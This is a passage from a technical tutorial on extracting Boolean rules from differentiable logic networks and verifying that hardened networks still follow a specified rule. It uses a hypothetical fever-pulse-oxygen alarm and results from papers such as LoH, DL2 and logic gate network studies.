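Training adjusts a number zᵢ, which can take any value, for each option. LoH subtracts the mean of the two largest numbers from all of them, so only the largest ends up positive. It then divides each result by a temperature and applies a sigmoid to get the option's weight. Exactly one weight is above 0.5, unless the two largest numbers are equal.

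The weights enter the formula as atoms do, so the rounding theorem for Gödel connectives applies to them too. After rounding, the selected option becomes "true AND F", which is F, and every other option becomes "false AND F", which is false, so the OR returns the selected formula. The extracted rule therefore matches the network's rounded output at every input, again excluding values of exactly 0.5.

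The shift ensures a single choice, and the connectives ensure that the extracted rule agrees with the network. Without the shift, two weights could exceed 0.5, and the extracted rule would be "F₁ or F₂", which agrees with the network but doesn't choose between F₁ and F₂. If we kept the shift but used product connectives, the extracted rule would still make a single choice but could disagree with the network.

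### A two-option example

Suppose training on "fever AND choose(fast pulse, low oxygen)" ends with the numbers 1.5 for pulse and 0.3 for oxygen. Their mean is 0.9, so the shifted numbers are 0.6 and −0.6. At a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.646 and 0.354. With two options, the weights always add to 1. Only the pulse weight is above 0.5, so the extracted rule is "fever AND fast pulse".

| | Patient A | Patient B |
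|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0.622 | 0.378 |
| Fast pulse (weight 0.646) | 0.690 | 0.982 |
| Low oxygen (weight 0.354) | 0.047 | 0.401 |
| Result of the choice, Gödel | 0.646 | 0.646 |
| Result of the choice, product | 0.455, wrong | 0.686 |
| Whole rule, Gödel | 0.622 | 0.378 |
| Whole rule, product | 0.283, wrong | 0.259 |
| Extracted rule | alarm | no alarm |

For patient A, the product network multiplies a selected weight by the value of a true atom and gets less than 0.5, so it raises no alarm, although the rule extracted from it does.

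A Gödel network matches its extracted rule throughout training. LoH uses the Gödel Trick, which adds random noise to the numbers before the shift, so each training pass applies a single Boolean rule drawn at random. With the numbers above and a noise scale of 1, about 77 per cent of passes use "fast pulse" and the rest use "low oxygen".

The operator can also be compiled as an AND of the terms "not wᵢ, or Fᵢ". Rounding gives the same rule, but the gradients differ. For example, suppose choose(r, true) appears inside an AND, and r has a weight of 0.6 and is already fully true for a patient. Both options are then true, so the data give no reason to prefer either. The AND version returns 1, which doesn't affect the surrounding minimum. The OR version returns 0.6, which may be the lowest value in the formula, so training may change the weight needlessly. Bizzaro and Daniele recommend the AND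 version inside ANDs and the OR version inside ORs. In their experiments with randomly generated clauses over ten variables, this choice led to higher accuracy and faster training.

Narrowing the set of candidate rules can make learning harder. Bizzaro and Daniele trained several LoH formulas to recover the same five-clause rule. Supplying one correct clause in advance helped, but requiring every clause to have exactly three conditions gave the worst results of the five versions tested, even though the target rule has that form. They suggest that this requirement ties the weights together, so training can't adjust each condition separately.

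### What lossless extraction leaves out

Lossless extraction guarantees only that the rule matches the network. If fast pulse and low oxygen always occur together in the training data, the data can't show which belongs in the rule. Training will select one anyway, and the extracted rule will include it. Lossless extraction also doesn't guarantee that the atoms mean what their names suggest. For instance, a video network's "fast pulse" output might respond to flushed skin.

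Classification into more than two classes needs an extra step that the rounding theorem doesn't cover. LoH learns one formula per class, then shifts the final scores the same way it shifts the weights, so that exactly one class exceeds 0.5. If two classes score 0.8 and 0.7, the network picks the first, but both formulas are true after rounding, so a purely Boolean rule set would need another way to choose between them.

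### Twelve datasets

Bizzaro and Daniele compared LoH with other models, including the Multi-Layer Logical Perceptron (MLLP), on 12 public classification datasets. MLLP is a rule-learning network with product connectives, and the Boolean rules extracted from it are called Concept Rule Sets. They converted all inputs to exact 0s and 1s before training, so any difference between MLLP and its extracted rules comes from rounding the weights.

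The table shows the mean F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections and here weights every class equally. Each model had 10 training runs per dataset.

| Model | All 12 datasets | Chess endings (18 classes) | Letters (26 classes) | Other 10 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| MLLP before extraction | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
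| Rules extracted from MLLP | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| LoH | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

LoH did worse than MLLP's extracted rules on the two datasets with the most classes. Bizzaro and Daniele suspect that their way of handling many classes caused this. On the other ten datasets, LoH was ahead on five, tied on four and slightly behind on one. They describe LoH as consistently better on these ten, which overstates the difference.

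Rounding MLLP lowered its F1 from 0.80 to 0.75 on an income-prediction dataset but raised it from 0.69 to 0.75 on a bank-marketing dataset. A small average drop in F1 can therefore occur alongside larger gains and drops on individual datasets. The comparison between LoH and MLLP doesn't isolate the effect of the connectives, because the two models also used different loss functions and separately tuned architectures.

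In a separate comparison on seven two-class datasets, MLLP's extracted rules had fewer clauses than LoH's on five. On bank marketing, however, MLLP's rules averaged about 119 clauses, compared with 14 for LoH. A person would struggle to check a rule that long, even though it is Boolean.

### Tic-tac-toe from images

A second test required the networks to learn atoms and rules together. The input was a finished tic-tac-toe board made of handwritten digits, with 0 for X, 1 for O and 2 for a blank square. The only label was whether X had won. An image network produced three numbers for each square, and these numbers had no preset meaning.

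After training, Bizzaro and Daniele named each output according to the digits that activated it, and used those names to test the extracted rules on exact symbolic boards. The table shows mean F1 over 30 runs. "OR of ANDs" and "AND of ORs" describe the form of the learned rule.

| Model | On images | Extracted rule on symbolic boards |
|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | 0.91 | none |
| Logic gate network | 0.96 | 0.37 |
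| MLLP, OR of ANDs | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| MLLP, AND of ORs | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| LoH, OR of ANDs | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| LoH, AND of ORs | 0.95 | 0.99 |

MLLP's image scores are from before rounding. Four of MLLP's 30 OR-of-ANDs runs got stuck, which lowered the average. LoH recovered the exact eight-line winning rule in four of its 30 OR-of-ANDs runs.

A rule can score well on finished boards without describing what a win is. The best OR-of-ANDs formula extracted from MLLP scored 0.991, and its first clause is true when O is absent from squares 1, 5 and 9, which form a diagonal. Every winning line includes at least one of these squares, so O can't have won. If the game ended before the board was full, X must have won. If the board is full, X occupies the whole diagonal and has also won. X has therefore won on every finished board where the clause is true, but the formula also classifies an empty board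 as a win for X.

### Networks that choose logic gates

The logic gate network in the table, introduced by Felix Petersen and colleagues in 2022, learns its rule by choosing a logic gate for each node. Each node takes two inputs from the previous layer through randomly chosen connections that stay fixed. There are 16 possible Boolean functions of two inputs, including AND, OR and "pass on the first input". During training, the node gives each of these gates a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of their soft versions. The soft gates use product connectives, so AND is a·b. Hardening keeps only the gate with the largest weight.

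The gate with the largest weight isn't always the one the node most resembles. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a node with a weight of 0.4 on "A", 0.3 on "B" and 0.3 on "A OR B".

| A | B | Node's output | Rounded output | "A OR B" | Heaviest gate, "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
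| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The node behaves like OR, but hardening reduces it to its heaviest gate, "A". When A is false and B is true, two other gates with a combined weight of 0.6 return true. The hardened node still returns false, because each of those gates weighs less than "A" on its own.

### Four weights instead of sixteen

The repair that Rüttgers and colleagues propose is to learn the truth table directly. A two-input gate has four possible input pairs, so the node needs only four weights between 0 and 1, one for each output. Its soft output is

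(1 − a)(1 − b)·w₀₀ + (1 − a)b·w₀₁ + a(1 − b)·w₁₀ + ab·w₁₁

Hardening rounds each weight at 0.5. In the example, the weights 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1 round to 0, 1, 1 and 1, which is the truth table for OR. For inputs of exactly 0 or 1, rounding always gives the Boolean gate closest to the soft node.

Choosing the closest gate doesn't guarantee agreement when the inputs are soft. With A at 0.1 and B at 0.6, the same node outputs 0.412, which rounds to false. Rounding the inputs first makes B true, so the hardened OR gives true. Inner nodes in a soft network regularly receive such values from the layer below, so errors can remain even when every node uses its closest gate.

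In training, the new design also needs a quarter of the memory, makes the backward pass up to 1.86 times as fast and converges in 8.5 times fewer steps. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, its accuracy was similar to the original design's and sometimes better. The savings grow with the number of inputs per node, since a three-input node would need 8 weights instead of 256.

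The four-weight version improves gradients because the original design includes each gate and its negation, whose slopes have opposite signs and tend to cancel. After 40 layers, the average gradient fell to about 10⁻³⁴ in the original design and still fell to about 10⁻¹⁶ with the four-weight version alone. Rüttgers and colleagues therefore also start each node close to "pass on the first input", which carries gradients through many layers.

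### Using hard gates during training

Another fix keeps the 16 weights but changes how the network trains. Yousefi and colleagues add random Gumbel noise to the gate scores and use only the gate with the highest noisy score in each forward pass. They still compute the gradient from the soft mixture, as in the straight-through estimator. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, this cut the accuracy gap between the soft and hardened networks by 98 per cent. Training was up to 4.5 times as fast, and no gates remained unused.

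They attribute the improvement to the noise. Averaged over the noise, the loss gains a term proportional to its curvature, so training should favour flat regions where small changes to the weights, such as rounding, do little harm. But their method makes two changes at once, adding noise and replacing the mixture with a single gate.

Kim (2026), in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, tested the two changes separately. Kim divides the accuracy lost in hardening into a selection gap, from replacing the mixture with its heaviest gate, and a computation gap, from replacing that gate's soft formula with its Boolean version. Kim then trained six-layer networks on images of handwritten digits whose pixels were exactly 0 or 1, which removes the computation gap. The table shows the selection gap, in percentage points, at the highest temperature tested.

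| Gate used in training | Noise | Largest gap during training | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | none | 24 | 0.6 |
| Mixture | Gumbel | 40 | 2.1 |
| Heaviest only | none | 0 | 0 |
| Heaviest only | Gumbel | 1.1 | 0.0 |

Adding noise to the mixture made the gap larger, while using a single gate almost eliminated it. This is strong evidence that the hard forward pass, rather than the noise, explains the improvement. A network that uses one gate at a time can't reduce the training loss as a mixture can, by blending gates that would each perform badly alone. However, the large gaps mostly closed by the end of training, and the mixture without noise never had a gap above 0.1 points at temperatures of 1 or below.

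Noise can also hurt training when the temperature is too low. At a temperature of 0.05, the network with noise and hard gates fell to about 51 per cent accuracy, compared with 98 per cent at higher temperatures. Nearly all the gradient then goes to whichever gate the noise selects, so an early bad choice can reinforce itself. Kim's solution, CAGE, starts with a high temperature in the gradient calculation and lowers it as the nodes become more confident. The forward pass doesn't use this temperature, so changing it can't reopen the selection gap. With CAGE, accuracy stayed above 98 per cent on digits at every setting, and around 58 per cent on CIFAR-10.

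The computation gap was small on ordinary greyscale digits, about 0.2 to 0.4 points. Kim calls it unavoidable for continuous inputs, but that depends on which soft gates the network uses. All 16 gates can be built from AND, OR and NOT, so Gödel versions would round correctly unless an input is exactly 0.5. The network would still have to round the last layer before counting votes for each class, because the soft values can add up to a different winner than the rounded ones.

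### Confidence doesn't guarantee the best circuit

A network with no gap can still harden into a poor circuit. Gerlach proves that a soft network can be optimal, with almost all of each node's weight on one gate, while the circuit built from the highest-weight gates is far from the best available.

The proof adds up many tiny weights. Suppose a network sums the outputs of 1,000 nodes, and the correct total is always 1. Each node has a weight of 0.999 on "always false" and 0.001 on "always true". The soft outputs add up to exactly 1, so the network makes no errors. Hardening sets every node to "always false", and the total becomes 0. Setting any one node to "always true" would make the hard circuit correct, but no individual node's weights show that it should be the one.

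Gerlach therefore tried selecting gates by their effect on the task, using the gradient to estimate how the loss would change if a node switched to a particular gate. Choosing the gate with the best estimate worked badly because that gate's output was often far from the node's current output, where the estimate is unreliable. The estimate was much more accurate for the heaviest gate, which usually changes the output very little.

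The resulting method, TaskFreeze, keeps the gate with the largest weight and uses the estimate only to decide when to freeze it. Once the estimate has predicted a lower loss at several checks in a row, the node becomes a hard gate, and the rest of the network continues training. The table compares the CIFAR-10 accuracy of the final hard networks for three network designs, one per column. "Freeze all at once" hardens every node partway through training.

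| Method | Compact-S | Compact-M | TreeLogicNet-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harden after training | 64.6% | 67.7% | 59.3% |
| TaskFreeze | 66.3% | 69.3% | 60.8% |
| Freeze all at once | 66.4% | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| CAGE | 63.3% | 68.2% | 60.0% |

TaskFreeze did 1.5 to 1.7 points better than hardening after training, but freezing all nodes at once did about as well. So most of the benefit seems to come from letting the network adapt to hard gates, not from carefully timing when each node is frozen. Although CAGE is designed to remove the selection gap, it did worse than ordinary hardening on Compact-S. A smaller gap can also mean that the soft network was less accurate, so a designer who wants an accurate hard rule should compare the accuracy of the hard rules.

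### Learning the cut-offs as well

The networks above mostly take inputs already converted to 0s and 1s. Differentiable logic networks, described in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (Suh and Jha, 2026), accept measurements directly. Their first layer applies a sigmoid with a learned position and slope to each measurement. Later layers learn each node's two inputs and its gate, and the final layer counts votes for each class.

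Training alternates between adjusting the gates and cut-offs while the connections are hard, and adjusting the connections while the gates are hard. Each part thus learns to work with a hardened version of the other. After training, every part becomes hard. A sigmoid with a positive slope becomes "measurement above c", where c is the measurement at which the sigmoid crosses 0.5, and the rule no longer includes the slope.

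Earlier work on logic networks found that gradients weaken as they pass back through the soft layers, so Suh and Jha add a second training signal. An ordinary neural network, the teacher, first learns the task. The logic network then learns to match the teacher's class probabilities as well as the correct labels. On 20 tabular datasets, this improved accuracy by up to 15 per cent, though the benefit varied widely. The number of logic operations barely increased, because the teacher is not needed after training.

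Training can shift a cut-off to compensate for an error in the soft network, and hardening then removes the error but keeps the shifted cut-off. For example, training can make up for the product network's low score for patient A by lowering the temperature cut-off from 38 to 37.93. Suppose another patient has the same pulse and oxygen readings but a temperature of 37.95. The soft network scores this patient at 0.392 and correctly gives no alarm. Hardening replaces the product with a Boolean AND but keeps the lower cut-off, so the rule now counts 37.95 as a fever and gives a false alarm.

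Hard comparisons and gates in the forward pass prevent this particular error, because patient A then has no effect on the cut-offs.

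## Checking that the network still follows the rule

Compilation, training and hardening can each change the network's true-or-false output, so a designer has to test the finished network against a specified rule. Running the quick tests first makes sense, because one failure makes the slower tests unnecessary.

The examples use the alarm with its original steepness values. The cut-offs are again 38.05, 100.5 and 91.95, each halfway between two adjacent readings that the instrument can show.

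### Corner cases and borderline cases

The first test sets the atoms to every combination of true and false (eight for the alarm) and compares the network's output with the rule's. This catches wiring mistakes such as a missing NOT. Using extreme readings, such as temperatures of 35 and 42, instead of exact 0s and 1s also catches reversed comparisons.

Every t-norm passes this test, but a network built from neurons may not. *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures* (2025) computes AND as σ(β(x + y − 1.5)), which is KBANN's two-input neuron with weight β. At β = 1 it has KBANN's layering problem. When all four atoms are true, "(A and B) and (C and D)" evaluates to 0.437, which rounds to false. Setting β above 2.2 prevents this.

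The second test uses readings just either side of each cut-off. It needs to vary several atoms together, because the product network's errors appear only when more than one atom is borderline. If the other atoms are firmly true or false, a t-norm and its matching OR pass the borderline atom's value through almost unchanged, so even the product network gets these cases right. The test can cover the combinations by giving each measurement four readings: far below the cut-off, one step below, one step above and far above. This makes 64 cases for the alarm.

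| Connectives | Missed alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0 | 0 |
| Product | 1 | 5 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 | 3 |

The result depends on the mix of firm and borderline readings. In the eight cases where all three atoms are borderline, the product network always sounds the alarm. It misses an alarm in only one case, when the temperature is 38.1, the pulse is 101 and oxygen is clearly normal.

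### Agreement on real data

The third test runs the network and the rule on real records. The designer should count missed truths, where only the rule returns true, separately from invented truths, where only the network does.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 records, 300 of which meet the alarm rule. The network is right on all 9,800 records with no reading near a cut-off. In the other 200, it misses 45 alarms and raises 15 false ones. It agrees with the rule on 99.4 per cent of all records, but it is wrong on 30 per cent of the borderline records and misses 15 per cent of the alarms. A network that never raised an alarm would still agree with the rule on 97 per cent of records. Reporting agreement separately for records near a cut-off makes the borderline errors visible.

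Even a network with a perfect score may sometimes break the rule. If it disagrees with the rule on one patient in a thousand, there is a 5 per cent chance that 3,000 random records will contain no disagreement. The score also applies only to patients like those in the records, and another ward may have more borderline fevers.

### Searching for counterexamples

A designer can search for a disagreement by gradient descent instead of waiting for one to turn up in the data. *DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) translates a constraint into a loss that is 0 exactly when the constraint holds and positive otherwise. The loss for "t at most u" is max(t − u, 0), and as in GradSAT, AND adds losses and OR multiplies them. The translation pushes each NOT inwards until it only reverses a comparison. A threshold of 0.5 has no meaning on this scale, because any positive loss means the constraint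 is false. For "pulse at least 100", a pulse of 99.5 has a loss of 0.5 and a pulse of 60 has a loss of 40.

DL2 also accepts queries, including searches for an input on which two networks disagree. In one example, the query is for an image that has the same top rows as a picture of a nine, but that one network classifies as 8 and the other as 9. The same kind of query can compare a network with a rule. To find a missed alarm, the designer searches for readings that meet the rule but give an output below 0.5.

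Fischer and colleagues warn that when the terms of a loss differ greatly in size, the optimiser tends to reduce only one of them. In training, they therefore take simple ranges out of the loss and, after each step, move any value outside its range back into it. For the alarm, the designer could restrict temperature to 38.1–42, pulse to 101–220 and oxygen to 92–100, then search within those ranges for the lowest output. With the product network, the lowest output is 0.295, at a temperature of 38.1, a pulse of 101 and oxygen of 100.

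A counterexample proves that the network breaks the rule, and anyone can check it by evaluating the rule and the network. A failed search doesn't rule out a violation, since it may have stopped at a local minimum or where the slope is nearly zero. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and Komendantskaya (2026) compared the results of such searches, or attacks, with those of neural network verifiers. They report that the two correlate well for networks trained with their own logic, and less well for other leading methods. For a network trained another way, a failed attack may be a poor guide to whether the network can be proved to follow the rule.

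### Proof by solver

A solver can search a range of readings for a case where the network and the rule disagree. If it shows that none exists, the network follows the rule throughout the range. Otherwise it returns a patient on whom they disagree.

Networks built from minimum, maximum and clamped sums are piecewise linear (made of flat pieces joined at edges), so a solver can represent them exactly. For m = min(x, y), the conditions are m ≤ x, m ≤ y, and either m = x or m = y. For the Łukasiewicz AND, s = max(0, x + y − 1), they are s ≥ 0, s ≥ x + y − 1, and either s = 0 or s = x + y − 1. The solver Z3, which CLN2INV used on its invariants, accepts such conditions. Each either-or can double the number of combinations to examine, so large networks may take too long to check.

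The sigmoids in the atoms are not piecewise linear, but the solver can avoid them in a Gödel network. Because the sigmoid is increasing, the solver can use each atom's steepness times its signed margin, with a threshold of 0. This doesn't work in a Łukasiewicz network, because the connectives add the atoms' values. There, a designer can replace each sigmoid with the straight line 0.5 + B(x − c)/4, limited to the range 0 to 1, which has the same slope at the cut-off c. The proof then holds only for the network with straight lines, so that is the one to deploy.

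Products and sigmoids are harder to verify because they curve. A verifier typically encloses the curve between simple bounds. If x and y both lie between 0.6 and 0.8, their product lies between 0.36 and 0.64, so it could fall on either side of the 0.5 threshold. The verifier then splits the range and checks each part, and it may run out of time where the output is close to 0.5.

The alarm is simple enough to check without a solver. With temperatures from 35 to 42, pulses from 30 to 220 and oxygen from 70 to 100, there are about 4.1 million possible readings, and a computer can try them all. A much shorter check is to test only four extreme patients. This is enough to tell whether the network follows the rule for every reading, because its output never falls when temperature or pulse rises, or when oxygen falls.

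| Patient | Temperature | Pulse | Oxygen | Rule | Product network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely meets the first branch | 38.1 | 101 | 100.0 | alarm | 0.295, wrong |
| Barely meets the oxygen branch | 35.0 | 30 | 91.9 | alarm | 0.512, right |
| Misses only on temperature and oxygen | 38.0 | 220 | 92.0 | no alarm | 0.712, wrong |
| Misses only on pulse and oxygen | 42.0 | 100 | 92.0 | no alarm | 0.731, wrong |

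Every patient who meets the rule scores at least as high as one of the first two patients, and every other patient scores no higher than one of the last two. If the network classified all four correctly, it would follow the rule on all 4.1 million readings. Checking only these four works for products and sigmoids, but not when raising one measurement can either raise or lower the output, as in "pulse above 100 or below 40".

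### ReLU networks as Łukasiewicz formulas

Many modern neurons apply the function max(0, x), called ReLU, to a weighted sum. Networks of such neurons compute piecewise linear functions, and so do the formulas of Łukasiewicz logic. Robert McNaughton proved in 1951 that these formulas compute exactly the continuous piecewise linear functions with integer coefficients whose inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1.

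*Neural Networks into Łukasiewicz Logic, with Applications to Formal Verification* (Preto and Finger, 2026) extends the correspondence to fractional coefficients and describes how to translate ReLU networks with a clamped output into formulas. It uses extra formulas to define the fractions. For example, "Z if and only if not Z" is a contradiction in Boolean logic, but in Łukasiewicz logic it is fully true only when Z is 0.5. The translation can therefore express the 0.5 threshold within the logic.

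A solver for Łukasiewicz logic can then determine whether any input raises the output to a given value. It can also check robustness, such as whether an output of at least 0.8 always stays at or above 0.5 after a small change to the input. The translation first lists every linear piece of the network, and this list can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen (2026), in *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas*, allow values outside the range from 0 to 1. They prove that, if the values are rescaled, ReLU networks with rational weights match Rational Pavelka Logic, which is Łukasiewicz logic with an added constant for every fraction between 0 and 1. The networks do not match plain Łukasiewicz logic in this way. A ReLU network also cannot compute the product of two inputs, so the product alarm has no exact translation of this kind.

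The resulting formula describes the network's numbers but doesn't necessarily recover the Boolean rule. For example, "x or x" means x in Boolean logic, but if x is the alarm's pulse atom, the Łukasiewicz version switches between true and false at a pulse of about 95 instead of 100.5. Many formulas also describe the same network. A designer can use any of them to analyse it, but reading one as a Boolean rule may give the wrong cut-offs.

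### Testing again after training

A proof applies to only one set of weights, so it no longer holds after the next training step. After training, the designer should repeat every test. If training was allowed to change the rule, each test should be run against both the original rule and the rule read off the trained network. For example, if training moves the temperature cut-off from 38.05 to 38.45, the corner test still passes, and so do borderline tests at 38.4 and 38.5 against the new rule. Only a test near the original cut-off shows that a patient at 38.1 no longer counts as feverish.

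A query for inputs on which the old and new networks disagree shows directly what training changed. The four-patient check also requires confirming that every steepness is still positive, because a negative steepness reverses the comparison it applies to.

If another network supplies the atoms, the designer must test that network separately with labelled atoms, because tests that start from the soft atoms can't detect a change in what those atoms mean.

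### What soundness proofs cover

Published soundness theorems don't replace these tests. Affeldt and colleagues (2024) define soundness in terms of the extreme values that stand for "true" and "false", which are 1 and 0 in fuzzy logics, so their theorem doesn't cover an output of 0.51 or even 0.99.

A sound logic can give a false statement a value well above 0.5. Ślusarz and colleagues give "5 is at most 3" a value of 0.75 in a Gödel logic that they prove sound. The 2024 definitions give the same value, 1 − (5 − 3)/(5 + 3). If the alarm scored "pulse at least 100" this way, every pulse above 33.3 would score above 0.5. The logic would still be sound, because the score is 1 only when the pulse is at least 100.

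Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* that guarantees about extreme values are of little use, because a training loss is never exactly 0 in practice. The criticism is fair for training, but a counterexample search can reach 0, because max(t − u, 0) is exactly 0 whenever t ≤ u. They instead prove that e^(−loss) equals the degree to which a network satisfies a specification in their logic, provided the specification has no quantifiers.

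This gives every loss a logical meaning, but thresholding the values doesn't always give the correct Boolean result. The values run from 0 to infinity and NOT turns a into 1/a, so the threshold is 1 instead of 0.5. The softened AND is (a^(−p) + b^(−p))^(−1/p), which on a logarithmic scale is the log-sum-exp minimum with k = p, so it can also give a false output from two true inputs. At p = 1, for example, two values of 1.2 combine to 0.6.

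Published tables of soundness results disagree, mostly because they use different definitions.

| Logic | Ślusarz and colleagues (2023) | Affeldt and colleagues (2024) | Affeldt and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | yes | yes | yes |
| Product | yes | yes | yes |
| Łukasiewicz | no | no | yes |
| Yager | no | no | unknown |
| DL2 | yes | yes, without NOT | yes, with the maximum as OR |
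| STL | no | yes, without NOT | only in the limit where AND is the minimum, without NOT |

The 2024 results for Gödel, product, DL2 and STL are proofs checked in Coq. Łukasiewicz logic fails because its OR can reach 1 when neither input does. The comparisons in this work give "1 equals 2" a value of 2/3, so "1 equals 2, or 1 equals 2" adds up to 4/3, which the logic caps at 1, the value reserved for truth, even though the formula is false. Yager logic has the same problem because it includes Łukasiewicz logic as a special case.

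The STL proof comes much closer to proving fidelity than the fuzzy-logic proofs do. It treats outputs of at least 0 as true and negative outputs as false, and shows that the results match the Boolean formula. It leaves out NOT because a true equality has value 0, and negating it gives 0 again, which would still count as true.

Affeldt and colleagues (2026) ask instead whether each logic has a system of proof rules that derives only inequalities that hold between soft values. Łukasiewicz logic has one, which explains the change from "no" to "yes". They still describe it as inadequate relative to Boolean logic, and they leave the full question for logics with numerical comparisons to future work. Their Gödel entry uses Gödel logic's own negation, so it doesn't cover networks that compute negation as 1 − x.

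### An undecided band

A designer who can't make a network always follow the rule can use two thresholds instead of one. Outputs above the upper threshold count as true, outputs below the lower one count as false, and outputs in between are left undecided. In a logical neural network (LNN), the parameter α sets a similar undecided range at every neuron, rather than only at the output.

The scores of the four extreme patients determine how wide the undecided band has to be. In the product network, the lowest score of any patient who meets the rule is 0.295, and the highest score of any patient who doesn't is 0.731. If the network gives a verdict only below 0.295 or above 0.731, every verdict is right. With the cut-offs between readings, patient A scores 0.404 and patient B scores 0.581, so both are undecided. A narrower band from 0.45 to 0.55 would give both the wrong verdict. The Łukasiewicz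 network would need a band from 0.087 to 0.963.

A band around 0.5 can protect a Gödel network from measurement error, though the network doesn't need one to correct its logic. Suppose readings can be off by 0.1 degrees, 2 beats and 0.4 points of oxygen. Multiplying these errors by their steepness values gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. Minimum, maximum and a change of sign can't increase the largest error, so the output's margin changes by at most 0.5. An output above σ(0.5) = 0.622 therefore stays above 0.5, and one below 0.378 stays below it. Preto and Finger check the same kind of guarantee for ReLU networks.

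For a patient with a temperature of 39 and an oxygen saturation of 98, the product network's band leaves pulses from 97 to 105 undecided, while the Gödel network's band leaves 98 to 103 undecided.

A band also removes correct answers. If it covered exactly the 200 borderline records in the hospital example, it would remove all 60 errors but also 140 correct answers. The error rate among answered cases means little without the share left unanswered, because a band from 0 to 1 would eliminate every error by leaving every case unanswered.

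The undecided cases also need a decision. If the readings are exact and the original rule is still the standard, the simplest solution is to apply the Boolean rule to the readings. If the uncertainty comes from the instrument or a perception network, applying the rule to the same uncertain values doesn't help, so a nurse has to measure again.
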